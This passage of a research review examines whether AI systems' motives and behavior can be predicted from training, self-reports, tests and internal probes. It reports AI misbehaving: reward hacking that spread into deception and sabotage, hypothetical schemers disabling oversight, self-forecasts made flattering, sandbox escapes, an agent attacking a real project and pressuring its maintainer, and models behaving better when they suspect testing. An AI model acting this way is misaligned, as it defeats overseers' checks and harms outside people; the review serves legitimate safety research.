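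Murayama and Jach expect models of the process to allow more precise predictions, but neither they nor the critics discussed here report testing whether such a model predicts individuals better than a motivation questionnaire does. In their commentary, Juliette Ratchford and Eranda Jayawickreme cite a ten-day study in which people's momentary goals, such as trying to be sociable, explained nearly three-quarters of the variance in how extraverted they were at the time. But people reported their goals and behavior together, so the study did not use goals to forecast behavior. In a later experiment, people told to pursue such a goal for 45 minutes reported acting more extraverted, which suggests that specific, short-term goals affect behavior.

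Centaur, which has no built-in theory of motivation, usually predicted people's choices better than specialized psychological models of how people learn or decide in particular tasks. This evidence is indirect, and the study did not compare either with motivation questionnaires, but it shows that a model of how people learn or decide does not necessarily give the best forecast of their choices.

A researcher using the information-seeking model would have to estimate several numbers for each student, such as her learning rate, and errors in these estimates could outweigh the benefit of a more accurate theory. To test the model fairly, the researcher would fit it to one month of a student's reading, then compare its forecasts for the next month with forecasts from a questionnaire and from the student's past study hours.

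## Can an AI system's motivations be predicted from its architecture and training?

An AI system's training data is moderately useful for predicting how it will behave, but its architecture alone helps very little. Neither reliably shows its motives, because quite different motives can produce the same behavior throughout training. This is true even though developers know far more about the design and training of their systems than psychologists know about anyone's upbringing.

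### Architecture

A network's architecture limits what it can compute, but before training its weights are random numbers and its output is nonsense. Knowing the architecture alone is therefore not enough to predict a system's motivations, just as the wiring diagram of the chip that ran three different games is not enough to tell which game it was running.

Researchers can test how much architecture matters by training the same network in different ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, training them further on small datasets. Each dataset had 6,000 questions and answers on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Copies trained on correct answers remained harmless, but those trained on incorrect answers also gave malicious or criminal advice on unrelated subjects. One copy trained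 on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Architecture cannot explain the difference, because all the copies had the same one.

Models with different designs often react similarly to the same data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. For each combination, they recorded whether fine-tuning made the behavior clearly more common. The dataset accounted for 33% of the variance in these results, the model for 19%, and the kind of behavior for 8%. The 19% reflects more than architecture, because the models also differed in their earlier training.

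The remaining 40% came from measurement error and from datasets that affected some models but not others. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes an extreme case of such a dataset in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. His team gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, which nobody could have predicted by reading them. The effect was much weaker or absent unless both models had started from the same trained network.

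### How training selects motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from reinforcement learning, which changes a network's weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. This strengthens whatever computations led to those actions. In a cleaning robot, for example, a computation might trigger a grabbing movement whenever the camera shows trash. If grabbing trash earns a reward, training will give that computation more influence. The model therefore predicts that a trained system will contain computations that training kept because of their effects on behavior.

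Mallen and Shlegeris call a computation a motivation if it favors whatever actions the system expects to bring about a particular result. Like Dennett, they attribute motives in order to predict behavior, without assuming that anything inside the network resembles a motive.

Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges answers. Suppose a task has ten tests, two of which wrongly fail any correct program, and the reward model gives 5 points to a confident answer but 4 to one that admits a problem. The table compares four possible motives in this case.

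| Motive | Behavior in training | Reward | Behavior after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | Writes a correct program and reports that two tests fail | 8 + 4 = 12 | Much the same |
| Get reward | Rigs the program to pass the wrong tests and hides the problem | 10 + 5 = 15 | Probably keeps pursuing whatever counts as a good score |
| Gain power for a long-term goal (scheming) | The same, because a high reward leads to release | 10 + 5 = 15 | May disable human oversight when it can |
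| A patchwork of narrow drives, such as passing tests and sounding confident | The same, from habit | 10 + 5 = 15 | Depends on the drives, and may resemble training |

Because the reward is flawed, the motive the developers intended earns less reward than the other three. Those three earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor any one of them, and nobody could tell them apart by watching the agent in training. A researcher faces the same problem when two formulas fit a sample equally well but predict different results for new cases. The researcher can collect new cases, but a developer cannot safely give an agent a real opportunity to take power just to see what happens.

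### Choosing between motives that fit equally well

If several motives earn the same reward, the outcome depends on which ones the network was likely to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this loosely to Bayesian inference, in which prior probabilities still matter after the evidence is considered. Suppose a helpful motive starts with 100 times as much influence as a reward-seeking one, and each round of training shifts the ratio by 10% in favor of reward-seeking. After 50 rounds, the ratio has shifted by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so reward-seeking is slightly ahead. A scheming motive that started with a tenth of the reward-seeking motive's influence would still have a tenth, because both earn the same reward.

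Mallen and Shlegeris offer arguments about these starting ratios but no measurements. One argument is that language models first learn to imitate human text and that current models stay fairly close to it. Many finish training without learning ways to cheat that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. Another argument is that a single general goal may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of special rules, which would favor reward-seeking or scheming over a patchwork of such rules.

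Another argument is that there are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers, because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to scheme. A commenter on the article objected that such counts tell us little unless we know how likely a network is to learn each goal. This seems right, since there are far more meaningless strings of letters than sentences, yet language models write sentences. Speed might favor reward-seeking over scheming, because a reward-seeker does not need to work out how a high score serves some distant goal, though narrow habits are faster than either. Another commenter pointed out that slowness counts against a motive only if it lowers the reward, so speed is already part of selection.

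These arguments conflict, and the behavioral selection model provides no way to weigh them. It also simplifies how companies develop AI. Developers test a system and retrain it if they dislike the results, which may remove a system that openly chases reward but keep a schemer that hides its aims. The order of events may matter too. If training penalizes a cheat early, the system may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

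A 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes what may be a larger gap. The original model leaves out an AI system's reflection on its own aims, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations." The follow-up also predicts that once AI systems can remember and communicate more reliably, they will influence one another's motives, as people do through culture.

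The model is more useful for identifying which motives remain possible than for forecasting which one will develop. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) judges that current misbehavior is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles the pursuit of good results in training and tests. This is an informed opinion, and the evidence does not yet rule out a patchwork of motives.

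### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, put much more weight on the imitation of human text. To predict text well, a network must learn to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. According to the persona selection model, later training selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, with whom users mostly interact. Under this model, developers can forecast the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character.

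Suppose the network starts out treating the Assistant as 99% likely to be helpful and 1% likely to be malicious. A helpful programmer leaves a security flaw in 1% of programs by mistake, while a malicious one does so in 50%. After one training example with an undisclosed flaw, Bayes's rule gives the malicious character a probability of:

(0.01 × 0.50) ÷ (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%

After a second example, the probability is 96%. But if the user asks for flawed code to use in a class on computer security, both characters would supply it, and the probabilities do not change. Marks and colleagues think training is probably not literal Bayesian updating, but the example shows why they expect context to matter so much.

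Some AI behavior is easier to explain as imitation than as a result of reward. Anthropic's model Claude sometimes writes "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. When researchers began an earlier Claude model's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal in discussions of dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that Claude's training ever rewarded that goal.

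They are less sure how much of an AI system's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network may have alien goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, the network may have no goals and simply run the character, as an operating system runs a program. In between, training a chatbot to keep people talking might teach the network to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if no character has that aim.

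In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked a harmless probability question or requested help poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless question 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Before its later training, the network showed no such preference. Preferences from the Assistant's training had apparently affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer reinforcement learning could produce goals that do not belong to any character, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

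### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and their colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. They called this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which coding requests were answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. The effect disappeared when they trained the model on secure code, and largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a security class.

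A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, complains that the most striking numbers depend on hand-picked questions. The gap between 20% and 6% supports this complaint. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also notes that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. But later studies leave little doubt that the effect exists. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data on 168 questions outside their training subject, and 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

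The security-class result fits the persona selection model well, because the code was almost the same and only the implied intention differed. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using no examples of bad answers and only giving the model a higher score when its own answers were wrong. The written reasoning of some of the resulting models included references to a "bad boy persona." Another explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of training, because some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behavior. Researchers still disagree about which explanation is correct.

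Both theories came after the discovery, so explaining it is weaker evidence for them than correctly predicting it would have been. A later experiment came closer to a prediction. Evans and his colleagues suspected that harmless data could also lead a model to adopt a bad character, and trained a model on 90 harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views. Evans told 80,000 Hours that his team had adjusted the setup to get this result. They had found a similar effect by accident, when a model trained on 19th-century bird names began to write as if it were living in that century. This happened with some models but not others, and Evans cannot yet explain why.

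The persona selection model also does not predict how much bad data it takes to change the character. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. Safety training before the experiment made no meaningful difference when the models learned from examples, but it reduced misalignment in reinforcement learning. The change was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought one model's rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1%.

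Such a low rate can be misleading if the bad behavior depends on context. Evans describes a model trained on ordinary recipes and a few seafood recipes that included poisons without disclosing them. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. This behavior looks more like the patchwork in the behavioral selection model than like one consistent character.

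### Learning to cheat

The training that companies actually use can produce similar effects. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which allowed this. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive users about its goals and sabotage AI safety research.

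OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues' model learned to cheat on real coding problems but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that had learned to cheat from examples cheated far more after reinforcement learning, including on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Cheating spread in each of these studies, but a forecaster could not have used either theory to predict how far.

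Anthropic's researchers also found a remedy, called inoculation prompting. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. This favors the persona selection model, because the instructions changed only the meaning of cheating, not the reward for it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether teaching a model beforehand that cheating is acceptable would work as well. They used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the way to pass was to cheat. They measured misalignment as the average of ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the law. Cheating made the model more misaligned, and inoculation prompting prevented this, as in the Anthropic study. They then trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described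 reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. After this training, the model spoke favorably of reward hacking and defended this view in debates, so there was good reason to expect it to stay harmless after learning to cheat.

The model that had read the documents became more misaligned instead, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that had learned to cheat without reading them. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical opinions previously unconnected to it, models that learned to cheat did adopt those opinions. The persona selection model is consistent with both results only if the network did not fully accept what it had read, which nobody could tell from its answers.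 In another team's replication, even inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. The score ranges also show that repeating the same training on the same model can give noticeably different results.

### Forecasts made before training

Few researchers have recorded a forecast before seeing the result. Betley and colleagues did survey experts before publishing their discovery of emergent misalignment, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the experts found it highly unexpected. Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor leading AI models could predict the unintended behavior that certain datasets would cause.

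Chen and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to do better. Their forecaster had to predict whether a given dataset would make a given bad behavior more common in a given model. They tested it on 426 cases with datasets it had not seen and with the five most capable models, which they had also held out. An AI agent first read samples of the dataset and wrote a report, and a second model used the report to score how strongly the data encouraged each bad behavior. A regression then turned four numbers into a probability, p:

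p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

Here α is how often the behavior appeared after earlier fine-tuning, γ is the dataset's score for that behavior, B is the dataset's highest score for any behavior, and b is how often the model already showed the behavior. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If B and γ are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%, whereas the same increase in b alone lowers it to 10%. The dataset's scores therefore affect the forecast far more than the model's existing tendency does. A dataset that encouraged one bad behavior usually produced several, as we would expect from the persona selection model.

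Given one randomly chosen case where the behavior increased and one where it did not, this method assigns the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading AI models that forecast from the data alone scored 48–65%. Three of them improved from 57–64% to 72–76% when they also saw how weaker models had responded to the same data, so a trial on a small model is informative even when its design differs.

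The method's average squared error was 0.134. Always forecasting 22%, the actual share of cases in which the behavior increased, would give an error of 0.173. The forecasts explain about 23% of the variance in new cases, close to the share of variance in people's behavior that their intentions explain. The comparison with people is loose, because these forecasts concern a change in a model's average behavior over 200 questions, which should be easier to predict than a single act.

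They also concern answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in a real task. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to find and remove suspicious examples from an ordinary training dataset. Models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer bad answers, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations. The researchers used only datasets of about 1,000 examples and did not test reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which models have learned to cheat.

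## Do an AI system's stated values and test behavior predict what it does later?

A language model's answers predict its other answers on the same subject well, but they predict its behavior in a different setting much less well. This is a practical problem because developers who cannot forecast a system's behavior from its training have to rely on questioning and testing it before release.

### Predicting decisions from beliefs

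The best predictions so far concern beliefs rather than motives. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number, the probability a model assigns to something, could predict the model's answers to many different questions. This approach is close to Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if attributing them reliably predicts its behavior.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials from a survey experiment, and the unknown was whether one version would produce a higher average than the other.

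For each case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision prompts covered four rules, each expressed in three ways. For example, they told the model in one prompt to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, and in another that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. Someone who only wanted the best average result would give the same answer to all three.

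The method assumes that the model has a hidden degree of belief, z, about each case, and that its probability p of answering "yes" depends only on z:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × ln(z ÷ (1 − z))

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each decision prompt from one set of cases. They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. For new cases, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. Suppose α is 4.16 and β is 3 for the prompt with the 20% rule. The predicted chance that the model chooses screening is then 83% if its other answers suggest a belief of 30%, but only 8% if they suggest a belief of 10%.

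For the most capable of the nine models, these predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the held-out answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. When Smolin and Wilder fitted the method to two of the three wordings and tested it on the third, or did the same with domains, it still explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance for the most capable models. Asking these models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all their other answers. Weaker models tended to follow different rules for different wordings, and were often more reluctant to say "yes" to a bet.

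Smolin and Wilder's result is not comparable to the finding that human intentions explain only about a fifth of the variance in behavior, because a belief about whether a patient is sick is not a motive. The prompts also gave the model the same facts each time, with no weeks in between for circumstances to change, and the predictions concerned differences among cases, not among models. A closer human equivalent would be to ask one doctor 16 questions about each of 500 patients, and her decisions might be easy to predict too. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that they tested only single decisions, not longer tasks.

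Even for a single decision, a model's belief can depend on the reasoning it happens to write. In two of the models, about half of the variance in the probabilities given for the same case came from differences in the reasoning written before the answer. Questioning one copy of a model therefore reveals less about another copy that reasons from scratch.

Models that carry out tasks sometimes act against what they appear to know. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a simple grid correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still tried to move in that direction. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can also predict an opponent's next move in a game but fail to adapt their own play.

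### Do preferences carry over to actions?

Language models have fairly consistent preferences, but these predict their advice much better than their work. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. They separately asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the orderings implied by the models' choices.

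These preferences predicted which recipient a model would advise a user to donate to, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give this advice more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less. Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its most and least preferred recipients. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required tools such as web search, though the researchers ran too few trials to detect a small effect.

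The correlation for donation advice is so high partly because the two questions are nearly the same. Asking a model which charity it prefers and then which one a user should support is like asking people whether they intend to exercise and then whether they would recommend it. Under Ajzen and Fishbein's rule that measures of intention and behavior should match, we would expect a strong correlation with donation advice and a weaker one with reading accuracy.

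In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompts said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Three other AI models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each prompt had promised.

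| First prompt compared with second prompt | How often judges preferred the text from the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to any model's work on any task. An appeal for effort usually improved the models' work, so they had room to do better. Their work got worse when success would fund something harmful, so they were not ignoring the promised outcomes. A strong aversion can therefore affect a model's work even though a milder preference does not. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override weaker preferences.

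*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a stronger link between preferences and effort. Models persisted longer at a task leading to a donation for some recipients than for others. Persistence may be more sensitive to preferences than the quality of work is, or the models' preferences among recipients may have been stronger in this study.

### Do value rankings carry over?

Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, studied broader values, such as academic excellence and legal justice. They used an existing set of 43,960 questions, each of which made a model trade off two values, and gave every value a score, θ, for each model. For a neutrally worded question, the probability that a model favors value A over value B is:

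P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 1.71 for "dramatic craft" and −0.02 for "narrative restraint", so it should favor drama over restraint about 85% of the time. xAI's Grok-4 scored 3.69 and −3.41, so it should favor drama more than 99.9% of the time.

The scores correctly predicted 62 to 88% of choices on new questions, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Hua and colleagues then had an AI agent hold longer conversations with the four models whose choices were most predictable. The scores still predicted better than chance which of two values a model would express more strongly, especially when the values' scores were far apart.

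The scores did not help predict refusals. Hua and colleagues wrote questions that a model might or might not refuse to answer, then reworded them to appeal to values the model ranked highly. If values determined refusals, models should have refused the reworded questions less often, but overall they did not. Only Grok-4 did, on one set of questions, and that could be due to chance. Hua and colleagues suspect that training gives models something like firm rules about refusing, which override their other values. This was an early, exploratory project, but it suggests that a value ranking may be least useful for predicting refusals, which developers most need to predict.

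Other studies have also found gaps between what models value and what they do:

- *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between the values that ten models endorsed and their decisions in 3,000 realistic dilemmas. The match was also weak for human participants. The models' decisions correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, so differences in their stated values could hardly have predicted differences in their decisions.
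- *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict the outcomes of the last round of several games. The most consistent errors concerned how much money the models would earn for themselves.
- *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether reasoning step by step would help models act on their stated values. It made the match slightly worse.

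### Personality questionnaires and self-forecasts

Researchers have also given language models personality questionnaires written for people. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found that the traits models reported did not reliably predict their behavior. Telling a model to adopt a particular personality changed its questionnaire answers but had little or no consistent effect on what it did.

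One objection is that broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions based on the theory of planned behavior. It tested 11 models on four tasks, varying settings such as the instructions and the randomness of the answers. Each correlation in the table measures how closely a model's behavior followed its stated intentions (or, for honesty, its attitude) as these settings changed.

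| Task | Questions and task in the same conversation | Questions and task in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence in its answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy, or giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when sorting words | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions and behavior. The personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive relationship overall. For stereotypes, the relationship was negative in both cases, so predictions based on the stated intentions would have been less accurate than guessing.

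Answering the questions seems to have changed the models' behavior, at least for sycophancy. The models reported similar intentions whether or not the task followed in the same conversation, but how sycophantic they were when it did was unrelated to how sycophantic they were when the task came in a separate conversation. Research on expected regret suggests that questions can affect people's behavior too. A forecast of what a model will do for another user has to rely on the result from separate conversations, because that user's conversation will not contain the questionnaire.

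Another possibility is that human questionnaires ask about the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted warnings. The models' answers were very consistent and fell into five groups. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was only 0.09. The correlation was higher for talkativeness, at 0.40, but it was −0.14 for caution, even though the human ratings of caution were the most reliable of the five. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

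A more direct approach is to ask a model to forecast its own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this for nine sets of tests, on behaviors such as lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, with separate results for different school and university subjects. The model had to forecast this rate for each subject.

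| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast for itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its forecast for itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

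The models seem able to predict something about how AI systems behave in general, but almost nothing about how they themselves differ from other systems. Leading models were no better at predicting these differences than smaller ones. Asking a model about itself mainly made the forecast more flattering. On tests where a high score was bad, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

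The best predictor of a model's behavior was how other models behaved, much as a person's past behavior often predicts what they will do better than their intentions do. This works only where models behave alike. Other models' behavior correlated at 0.89 with how often a model cheated on different tasks, but at −0.09 in one test of whether agents follow the policies they are given, where models differed much more. Training four of the models on records of their own behavior improved some of their self-forecasts, but it also changed the behavior they were forecasting.

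### Does behavior in one test carry over to another?

Observing a model's behavior avoids relying on what it says about itself, but how well a test predicts later behavior depends on how closely it resembles the later situation. Blandfort and Pawar had an AI model invent new scenarios from descriptions of their tests, then measured how models behaved in those scenarios. Behavior in the new scenarios correlated at only 0.14 with behavior in the original tests. The correlation was higher, at 0.56, for one set of tests that measured harmful acts, such as blackmail, by agents.

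Some kinds of behavior carry over better than others. *Read and Ignore* (2026) ran ten models as agents without a specific task, first in a bare test environment and then in four realistic public service settings. Models that often produced something in the bare environment also tended to do so in the realistic settings, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was only 0.19 for how often models read the available records, and one model's reading rate changed by 55 percentage points. A developer who had only the results from the bare environment could not have known which of them to rely on.

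### Replaying an incident

After an AI agent misbehaves, researchers can put it back in the same situation and change one detail at a time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, did this after an incident in July 2026. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models, with internet access on and safeguards against misuse off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

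Mythos 5 may have attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise. The Institute tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, so a mistaken belief about the target does not seem to explain the attacks, unless the model did not believe the researchers. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so its stated judgment was a poor guide to its behavior.

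Replay lets researchers see how the same system acts with and without a change, which they can never do with a person. A language model's weights stay the same after training unless someone changes them, and the information an agent has about its current task is usually stored as text. Researchers can restore that text up to a chosen moment and run the model from there as many times as they like. They can also question one copy without affecting what another does.

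Because a model's output is partly random, estimating how likely a behavior is takes many replays of the same scenario. Suppose an agent attacks in 60 of 100 replays of the original scenario and in 58 of 100 when told that the target is real. The true effect of that information could still be anywhere from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 12. Reliably detecting an effect of 5 points would take around 1,500 replays of each version, which is possible with a model but not with a person.

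Replay is more useful for explaining an incident than for forecasting the next one, because someone has to know which situation to recreate. It also shows the model's behavior only in that situation and close variations of it.

### When a model suspects that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, makes good test results harder to interpret. In the Institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output also more often described the situation as a test. The newer models might be safer, or they might behave better only when they suspect a test.

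The same uncertainty affects tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to be closed off from everything else. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in one of its tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether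 it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behavior, a developer can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. If suspicion always makes it behave well, only the other 40 tests are informative, and the developer can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 7% of similar cases where it doesn't suspect a test.

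The true effect is probably between these extremes, because a model that mentions it might be in a test may not believe it or act on it. Suspicion can also make behavior worse. Anthropic describes four incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes nothing is real may take actions it would otherwise avoid, so test results could be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

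Developers can check for such effects by comparing tests with records of ordinary use, much as the step-count researchers used records from before people joined. This works for common behavior such as flattery, but serious misbehavior may be too rare to check this way. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

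### Teams of agents

Even an accurate forecast for one agent may not apply to a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, a pattern psychologists know from human groups, where everyone expects someone else to act. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and when they found one, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

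Adding agents does not necessarily make up for each one checking less. Suppose an agent working alone checks a risky change 90% of the time, but each member of a team of four checks it only 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A developer who extrapolated from tests of the agent alone would expect all four to skip the check once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴), but they would skip it about one time in four.

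How the team is organized also affects the result. Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming one agent as responsible for safety helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish safety requirements for the others. Letting agents talk in a group chat or criticize one another's work did not reliably help. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed these differences, so a developer who plans to use a team has to test the whole team, organized as it will be in use.

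## Do an AI system's internals reveal what it will do?

A language model's internals can help researchers forecast its next answer, and they sometimes show whether it is lying about a particular goal. There is much less evidence that they reveal lasting motives. Researchers have good reason to examine internals because several motives can produce the same behavior throughout training, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

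### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, built probes to forecast six behaviors while a model was still reasoning, such as complying with an unsafe request or siding with a user who is in the wrong. They trained and tested each probe in five steps:

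1. Give the model a prompt and collect ten responses, each containing written reasoning and a final answer.
2. Cut each response off after its first sentence, its second and so on, and have the model finish it ten times from each cut. If the model complies in seven of the ten, the label for that point is 0.7.
3. Record the activations of one middle layer at the end of each sentence. There are thousands of them.
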